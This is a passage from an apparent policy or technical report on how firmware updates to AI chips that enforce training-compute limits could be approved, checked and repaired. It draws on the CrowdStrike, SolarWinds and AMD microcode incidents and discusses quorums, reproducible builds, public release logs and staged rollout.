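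A baseline can also become unsafe without any bug. As training methods improve, a small group of chips can do more, and researchers may discover long after a model's approval became permanent that the model is dangerous. The limit is difficult to set even at first, because the main rules achieve little if it is too high, and owners are hardly better off than with no baseline if it is too low. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says the first versions of the technology may have to do without a baseline. A baseline should permit very little at first, since the quorum can always allow more later.

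### Changeable rules as commitments

An agreement to limit AI training is worth more if its members can't easily abandon it. Critics can object that an updatable rule is a weak commitment because the parties who made it can also remove it. Under a 3-of-5 quorum, for example, any three states could remove a limit that all five promised to keep.

Requiring all five signatures largely answers this objection, because no state can leave by rewriting the rules on its own. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes this as one of the main advantages of building rules into chips. But unanimity also lets any one state block a repair, so strengthening the commitment makes the mechanism harder to repair.

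Two proposals are meant to restrict what future updates can do. Under the more ambitious one, the chip would reject certain kinds of rule, such as any that discriminate against a particular state. This is very difficult to write as a precise technical test, because a limit on one type of chip may look neutral even if only one country uses that chip.

The simpler proposal is a ratchet, which lets rules change only by becoming more permissive. An agreement can achieve this by making updates voluntary, because owners will install only those that give them more freedom. But a security repair that closes a loophole makes the chip less permissive for its owner. A voluntary system can't force anyone to install the repair, and a chip that strictly enforced the ratchet might have to reject it.

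Fixed-term commitments avoid some of these problems. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners could lock their own chips to a set of rules for a fixed period and prove to others that they had done so. Even the owners couldn't cancel early. Two rivals could take turns locking part of their stock, so that neither had to commit everything first. If each commitment lasted 90 days and both sides promised to renew 30 days before the end, a missed renewal would give the other side 30 days' warning. The lock should cover the rules but not security repairs, because otherwise a flaw found on the first day would go unrepaired for 90 days.

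Even a rule that nobody can change binds states for only a limited time. A state that can manufacture AI chips can leave gradually by making new ones without the mechanism, and the old chips lose importance within several years. A permanent rule therefore adds less commitment than it appears to, while its mistakes can last until the old chips no longer matter.

### Possible remedies for a blocked repair

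An agreement could use separate channels for repairs and new rules. For example, a repair might need approval from only four of five states, while a new rule would need all five. No single state could then block a repair, and the chance that a sound repair passes in the earlier example would rise from 0.590 to 0.919.

A chip can't determine whether a file is really a repair. It can block the repair channel from replacing the file that contains the rules, but new firmware can change the effect of a rule without touching that file. For example, if the new code counts only half of all operations, a limit of 10^26 operations in effect doubles. Reviewers would have to check every repair for such changes, and any four states that agreed to cheat could ignore the reviewers. Separate channels also leave the other states bound by a rule that their rival has already escaped.

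Emergency repairs could need even fewer signatures if they expired. Three of five states might be able to install a repair for 30 days, but making it permanent would take all five. If the designer has the chip return to the old firmware on day 31, the flaw comes back, and the rollback counter can't advance until the repair becomes permanent. If the chip stops working instead, three states could disable everyone's chips by installing a repair and letting it expire. Letting the three renew the repair avoids both problems but gives them permanent control.

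A reasonable compromise would be to permit a few renewals of exactly the same file. The other states would need to inspect it only once, and the three couldn't add anything to it later. This would allow perhaps three or four months for negotiation, which may be enough for an ordinary dispute, but a state that benefits from the flaw would probably wait out that time.

Suspending the agreement deals more directly with that state's advantage. For example, if a repair stayed blocked for 60 days, four of the five states could release everyone's chips from the affected rule. The blocking state would then have less reason to refuse, because it would no longer be the only one free of the rule. However, it would keep any lead it had gained before the others noticed. Any four states that simply wanted to leave could also use a minor flaw as an excuse for suspension, which would restart the race that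 the agreement was meant to prevent. Limiting the suspension to one rule would reduce that danger, and the states could require someone to demonstrate the flaw on a test chip first.

Combining 4-of-5 repairs with limited suspension seems more promising than emergency repairs alone. The states would have to build both into the chips before the first sale, because adding them later would change the update rules, and a state that already knew of a useful flaw could refuse to sign that change.

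## Faulty and hostile updates, and how to check for them

Valid signatures show that the right parties approved an update, but the update may still be bad. A mistake in its code can break the machines that install it, or an intruder can hide hostile code in a release before anyone signs it. If the code that checks signatures has a flaw, a device may accept updates that nobody approved.

### An honest mistake at CrowdStrike

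CrowdStrike sells software that companies install to detect attacks on their computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows machines a new file of detection rules that crashed them. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file had by then affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

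CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the file could crash a computer even though it contained configuration data, not program code. Rules of this type had 21 fields, but the installed program supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Nobody had noticed, because every earlier rule and all 12 of the company's automated test cases accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read a value for it. One of the new rules required a particular value there. The program tried to read the missing value, and because part of the program runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. A separate tool had checked the file before release, but that check was also based on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

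CrowdStrike released new code much more carefully than new rule files. It sent new versions of the program first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent rule files to everyone at once, and customers couldn't delay them.

This case raises a problem for Petrie and Aarne's suggestion that new values in a parameter file could need fewer approvals than new firmware. Limiting the values to a set range wouldn't have prevented the crash, because the new rule met the checking tool's standards. A new value can trigger a bug already in the code, and this bug had been in customers' machines for almost five months.

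The same could happen with a compute threshold. Suppose the firmware stores a training run's total operations in 12 bytes, the size that Petrie and Aarne suggest for each chip's count. Twelve bytes can hold numbers up to about 8 × 10^28. Raising the limit to 10^29 would change one number in the parameter file, but the count could never reach the new limit, so the rule would stop working.

CrowdStrike's file looked correct, so more signatures probably wouldn't have helped, but running it on the actual program would have. Fewer approvals for parameter files therefore seem defensible if every new file is still tested on each firmware version in use and then reaches chips in stages. A single number is also easier to test than a rule with 21 fields, because the manufacturer can try both ends of the permitted range before the first sale.

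### Hostile code with SolarWinds' signature

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for managing computer networks. The US Congress's audit office, GAO, published *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), which reports that intruders entered the company's network as early as January 2019. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

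In October 2019 SolarWinds unknowingly sent customers a version of its Orion software containing intruders' test code. By February 2020 the intruders were adding a backdoor, which SolarWinds signed and delivered through its normal update process, according to Krebs on Security (2021). They didn't need to steal the signing key. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis of their tool, explains that the tool replaced a source file while SolarWinds was compiling Orion, without making the developers suspicious.

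SolarWinds estimates that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update to its Orion software, and the intruders then focused on a smaller group of valuable targets, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents* reports that the attack compromised nine federal agencies. The government's cybersecurity agency first warned other federal agencies in December 2020, about ten months after the intruders put the backdoor into Orion.

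A quorum wouldn't necessarily have stopped this, because if five parties all receive the same finished file from an infected build machine, they may all sign it without noticing the backdoor.

### Flaws in the update check at AMD and Supermicro

Google researchers found that several generations of AMD processors, from Zen 1 to Zen 5, didn't properly check the signatures on new microcode. According to Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025), someone with administrator rights could load any microcode and potentially change how the processor carried out instructions. This is a risk for cloud customers, who don't know the cloud company's administrators, and for AI regulators, because the owner whose use of the chip they want to verify has those rights.

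AMD says the flaw is in the processor's ROM, but it was able to fix the vulnerability with new microcode. This apparently works because the computer's start-up firmware, the BIOS, loads the corrected microcode early in every start. The full repair therefore has to come from the computer's manufacturer. *EntrySign* (2026), from the makers of the Ubuntu Linux operating system, warns that ordinary system updates aren't enough. An owner who wants to keep the vulnerability can refuse the new BIOS, but a customer can check AMD's attestation report to see whether a machine has the repair.

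The management controllers in servers, including AI servers, have had similar problems. In 2025 the security company Binarly reported two flaws in how controllers on Supermicro's boards validate new firmware. One bypassed a fix Supermicro had released earlier that year. If a designer put governance logic on the management controller, the server's owner could use such a flaw to replace that logic with their own.

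### What each check can catch

No single check deals with all of these failures. The table lists six checks, roughly in the order they apply to a release.

| Check | Honest mistake | Hidden hostile code | Flaw in the update check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published source | Reviewers may find it | Catches some code in the source, but misses code added during the build | Reviewers may find it if the boot code is public too |
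| Reproducible build | No help | Catches code added on one build machine, but misses code in the source | No help |
| Public release log | No help | Exposes secret releases, but not a backdoor in an ordinary one | Helps only if something outside the flawed code compares the chip's firmware with the log |
| Staged installation | Catches quick, visible failures | Misses code that stays hidden | No help |
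| Recovery image | Gets a broken machine working again | Helps remove the code after someone finds it, if the image is clean | No help, and an old image may bring the flaw back |
| Attestation | Identifies chips with the faulty version | Identifies chips with the hostile version after someone finds it | Catches unapproved firmware if that firmware can't alter the report |

### Rebuilding the firmware independently

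Reading Orion's published source wouldn't have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, because the intruders added it during compilation. A reproducible build closes this gap:

1. The manufacturer gives several independent parties the source, along with the exact compiler version and settings.
2. Each party compiles the source on its own machines.
3. Each compares the hash of its result with the hash of the manufacturer's unsigned file.
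4. If the hashes match, the parties sign. If one differs, they look for the cause first.

Builds can differ even without tampering, because compilers often insert the date or folder names. Engineers have to remove these differences before the comparison can reveal tampering.

To get past this check, an intruder has to corrupt every builder in the same way. That is still possible if they all download the same infected compiler, or if the source relies on an outside component that someone has altered. *Firmware Secure Updates Meet Formal Verification*, by Tacchella, Beozzo and colleagues (2026), points out that one update system, The Update Framework, doesn't cover attacks on such components. The paper proposes that each update include a list of its components, so that a device can reject the update if any of them is vulnerable. The US government called for such lists in May 2021, after the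 SolarWinds hack.

### Reviewing proprietary firmware

AI chip makers generally keep their designs and firmware secret. Even companies that distribute such firmware may know little about it. Red Hat, for example, writes in *CVE-2024-56161*, its notice about the AMD flaw, that it has "very limited to no visibility and control" over other companies' binary files. A manufacturer could let a few reviewers read and compile its source under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the resulting hash, but the public would then have to trust those reviewers.

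Another option is to check the finished file. Tacchella and colleagues propose that updates carry machine-checkable proofs that they preserve certain properties. For example, a proof could show that every path the program can take is the same as in an approved version. The device or a trusted server checks the proofs before installation. The method can work without the source code.

The choice of which property to prove matters a great deal. A repair that adds a missing check also adds a path, so it would fail the strict rule against new paths. A looser rule allows new paths as long as the old ones remain, but a backdoor on a new path might pass it. The property can also be wrong. A valid proof that CrowdStrike's new rule used no more than 21 fields would not have prevented the crashes.

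The maker of FlexHEG's guarantee processor could publish its design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. The manufactured chips might still differ from the published design, so Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips. They also suggest running the same code on three processors from different manufacturers and acting on a majority vote. But they note that using several processors may make it easier for a single compromised one to sabotage the chip.

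### Logging every release

A public log is meant to prevent secret releases. Its operator arranges the hashes of all signed releases in a tree, much as LMS does with its one-time keys, and signs the top hash. Each firmware file comes with the hashes the chip needs to recompute the top hash. For a log of 1,000 releases, these are ten hashes of 32 bytes each, or 320 bytes. The chip rejects the firmware if its result doesn't match the signed top hash.

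The operator can add releases but can't remove or change one unnoticed, because anyone who saved an earlier top hash can check that the new tree still contains everything in the old one. A dishonest operator could keep one log for the public and another for a particular customer's chips. To prevent this, independent witnesses can compare top hashes and add their own signatures, which the chip would also require.

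A government could order a manufacturer to sign special firmware for one country's chips. The manufacturer could comply, but the chips would accept the firmware only if its hash were in the log, where anyone could see the entry and ask what the firmware is for.

A binary can appear in a log and still be harmful. The hostile versions of Orion were ordinary releases that went to thousands of customers, so a log would have included them. Once the hostile code was discovered, investigators could have used the log as a complete list of releases to examine.

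### Installing in stages and recovering from failure

After the July 2024 crash, CrowdStrike began sending new rule files to a small test group first and then to larger and larger groups, monitoring each stage before starting the next. If the faulty file had gone first to 1% of the machines it eventually hit, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

The first group of chips to receive an update must be large enough to reveal a problem. If an update breaks one chip in 100, a random group of 100 chips has a 37% chance of showing no failure, because 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. With 500 chips the chance is below 1%. The regulator should assign chips to groups at random, since an owner who benefits from a flaw would want to receive the repair last. Releasing updates in stages is much less useful against code designed to stay hidden. The SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed for about ten months,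 which is far too long to delay a security repair.

Withdrawing a bad file doesn't help machines that have already crashed. Microsoft had to publish instructions and scripts for repairing them by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to be back online.

A recovery image can make manual repairs unnecessary. The device keeps a working version of its firmware in a second storage area and returns to it if the new version doesn't start properly. *ASSURED*, an update system for small connected devices by Asokan, Nyman and colleagues (2018), supports returning to an earlier version. It also lets the local operator decide when to install an update and verify that the installation succeeded.

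On an AI chip, a recovery image can conflict with rollback protection. If the rollback counter advances before the new firmware starts successfully, the chip will reject its own recovery image. If the counter advances only after a successful start, an owner can make the start fail on purpose and keep using the old version. The designer could avoid both problems by letting the recovery image install updates but not run AI workloads. A bad update would then leave the chip idle only until a repair arrived.

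Attestation can then show whether a chip is running a version that passed these checks, because the verifier can reject any firmware that isn't in the public log. But the attestation report can't be trusted if an owner can use a flaw in the update check to replace the code that produces it.

### Review time against exposure time

Every check takes time, and the flaw stays open in the meantime. Publishing the repair lets honest owners install it, but also lets attackers find the flaw by comparing the old firmware with the new. Publishing the source code makes this comparison easier.

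AMD learned of its microcode flaw on 25 September 2024 and fixed it about two and a half months later, according to 3DTested's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability*. TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability* reports that news of the flaw leaked the month before the public disclosure. Adding reviewers makes such a leak more likely, because each reviewer must learn of the flaw before the public does.

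With a 30-day repair time and 30-day licences that force owners to update, the longest exposure is 60 days. Suppose reviewers need another 14 days and staged installation takes 7, with licences requiring the new version only afterwards. The longest exposure rises to 81 days. How much of that time outsiders have to learn about the flaw depends on the kind of review:

| Kind of review | Longest total exposure | Exposure after the repair becomes public |
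|---|---|---|
| Confidential | 81 days | 37 days |
| Public | 81 days | 51 days |

A confidential review gives most attackers less time to exploit a flaw. If the reviewers are rival states, however, each learns how the flaw works two weeks before anyone has to install the repair, and each may have thousands of its own chips on which to use it.

Two weeks of review matters more when owners install updates quickly. Tacchella and colleagues cite a study of 1.06 million devices on the public internet whose firmware was 19.2 months old on average. Two weeks makes little difference for devices like these, but it makes much more if licences force every owner to update within a month.

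The manufacturer could publish the firmware and its log entry immediately but hold back the source until licences have moved nearly all chips to the new version. Independent builders would confirm in confidence beforehand that the source compiles to the logged file, and the public could repeat the check later. A mismatch would reveal that the manufacturer or the builders had made a mistake or cheated. Holding back the source would slow skilled attackers but not stop them, because they could still compare the old and new binaries. Encrypting the firmware would slow them more, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking the file.

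If evaders are already using a flaw widely, a long review before release protects very little, so it makes sense to release a small repair quickly and review it fully afterwards. If only the person who reported the flaw seems to know about it, the manufacturer can complete the full review before releasing the repair.

### Equipment that both sides have to trust

Arms-control inspectors have a similar problem with their measuring equipment. A radiation detector could help an inspector confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, but the full measurement might reveal secrets of the warhead's design. The equipment can instead analyse the measurement internally and show only a red or green light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002.

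The host country certifies the device, which includes checking that it reveals nothing beyond what the light shows. The inspector authenticates it by checking that the light shows the correct result. One approach is to build several identical copies and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle. The host may keep the device used for the measurement afterward, because its memory could contain secrets.

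Changing the device can require both sides to repeat their work. A fix the inspector wants might create a leak, and a fix the host wants might make the light less reliable. This is a strong reason to keep the equipment simple and change it rarely.

The owner of an AI chip is in the host's position, worrying that new firmware might leak a model's weights, while the regulator, like the inspector, worries about false reports. But AI chips need repairs more urgently than warhead detectors do. The two sides can leave a flawed detector in storage while they negotiate, whereas AI chips keep running, so the longer the negotiations take, the longer the flaw can be exploited.

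A designer could reduce the repeated work by sending all reports through a small, fixed output gate. If the gate lets out one yes-or-no answer a day at a set time, even hostile firmware can leak only 365 bits a year through it. The owner could then certify the gate once, as long as the firmware had no other way to send data to the regulator. The gate would have to sign the answers itself, because some signature algorithms use a random number in which firmware could hide more data. The regulator would still need to authenticate every release, since new firmware can change when the chip answers yes. Both sides would also have to examine the gate thoroughly before the first sale, because any mistake in it would be permanent.
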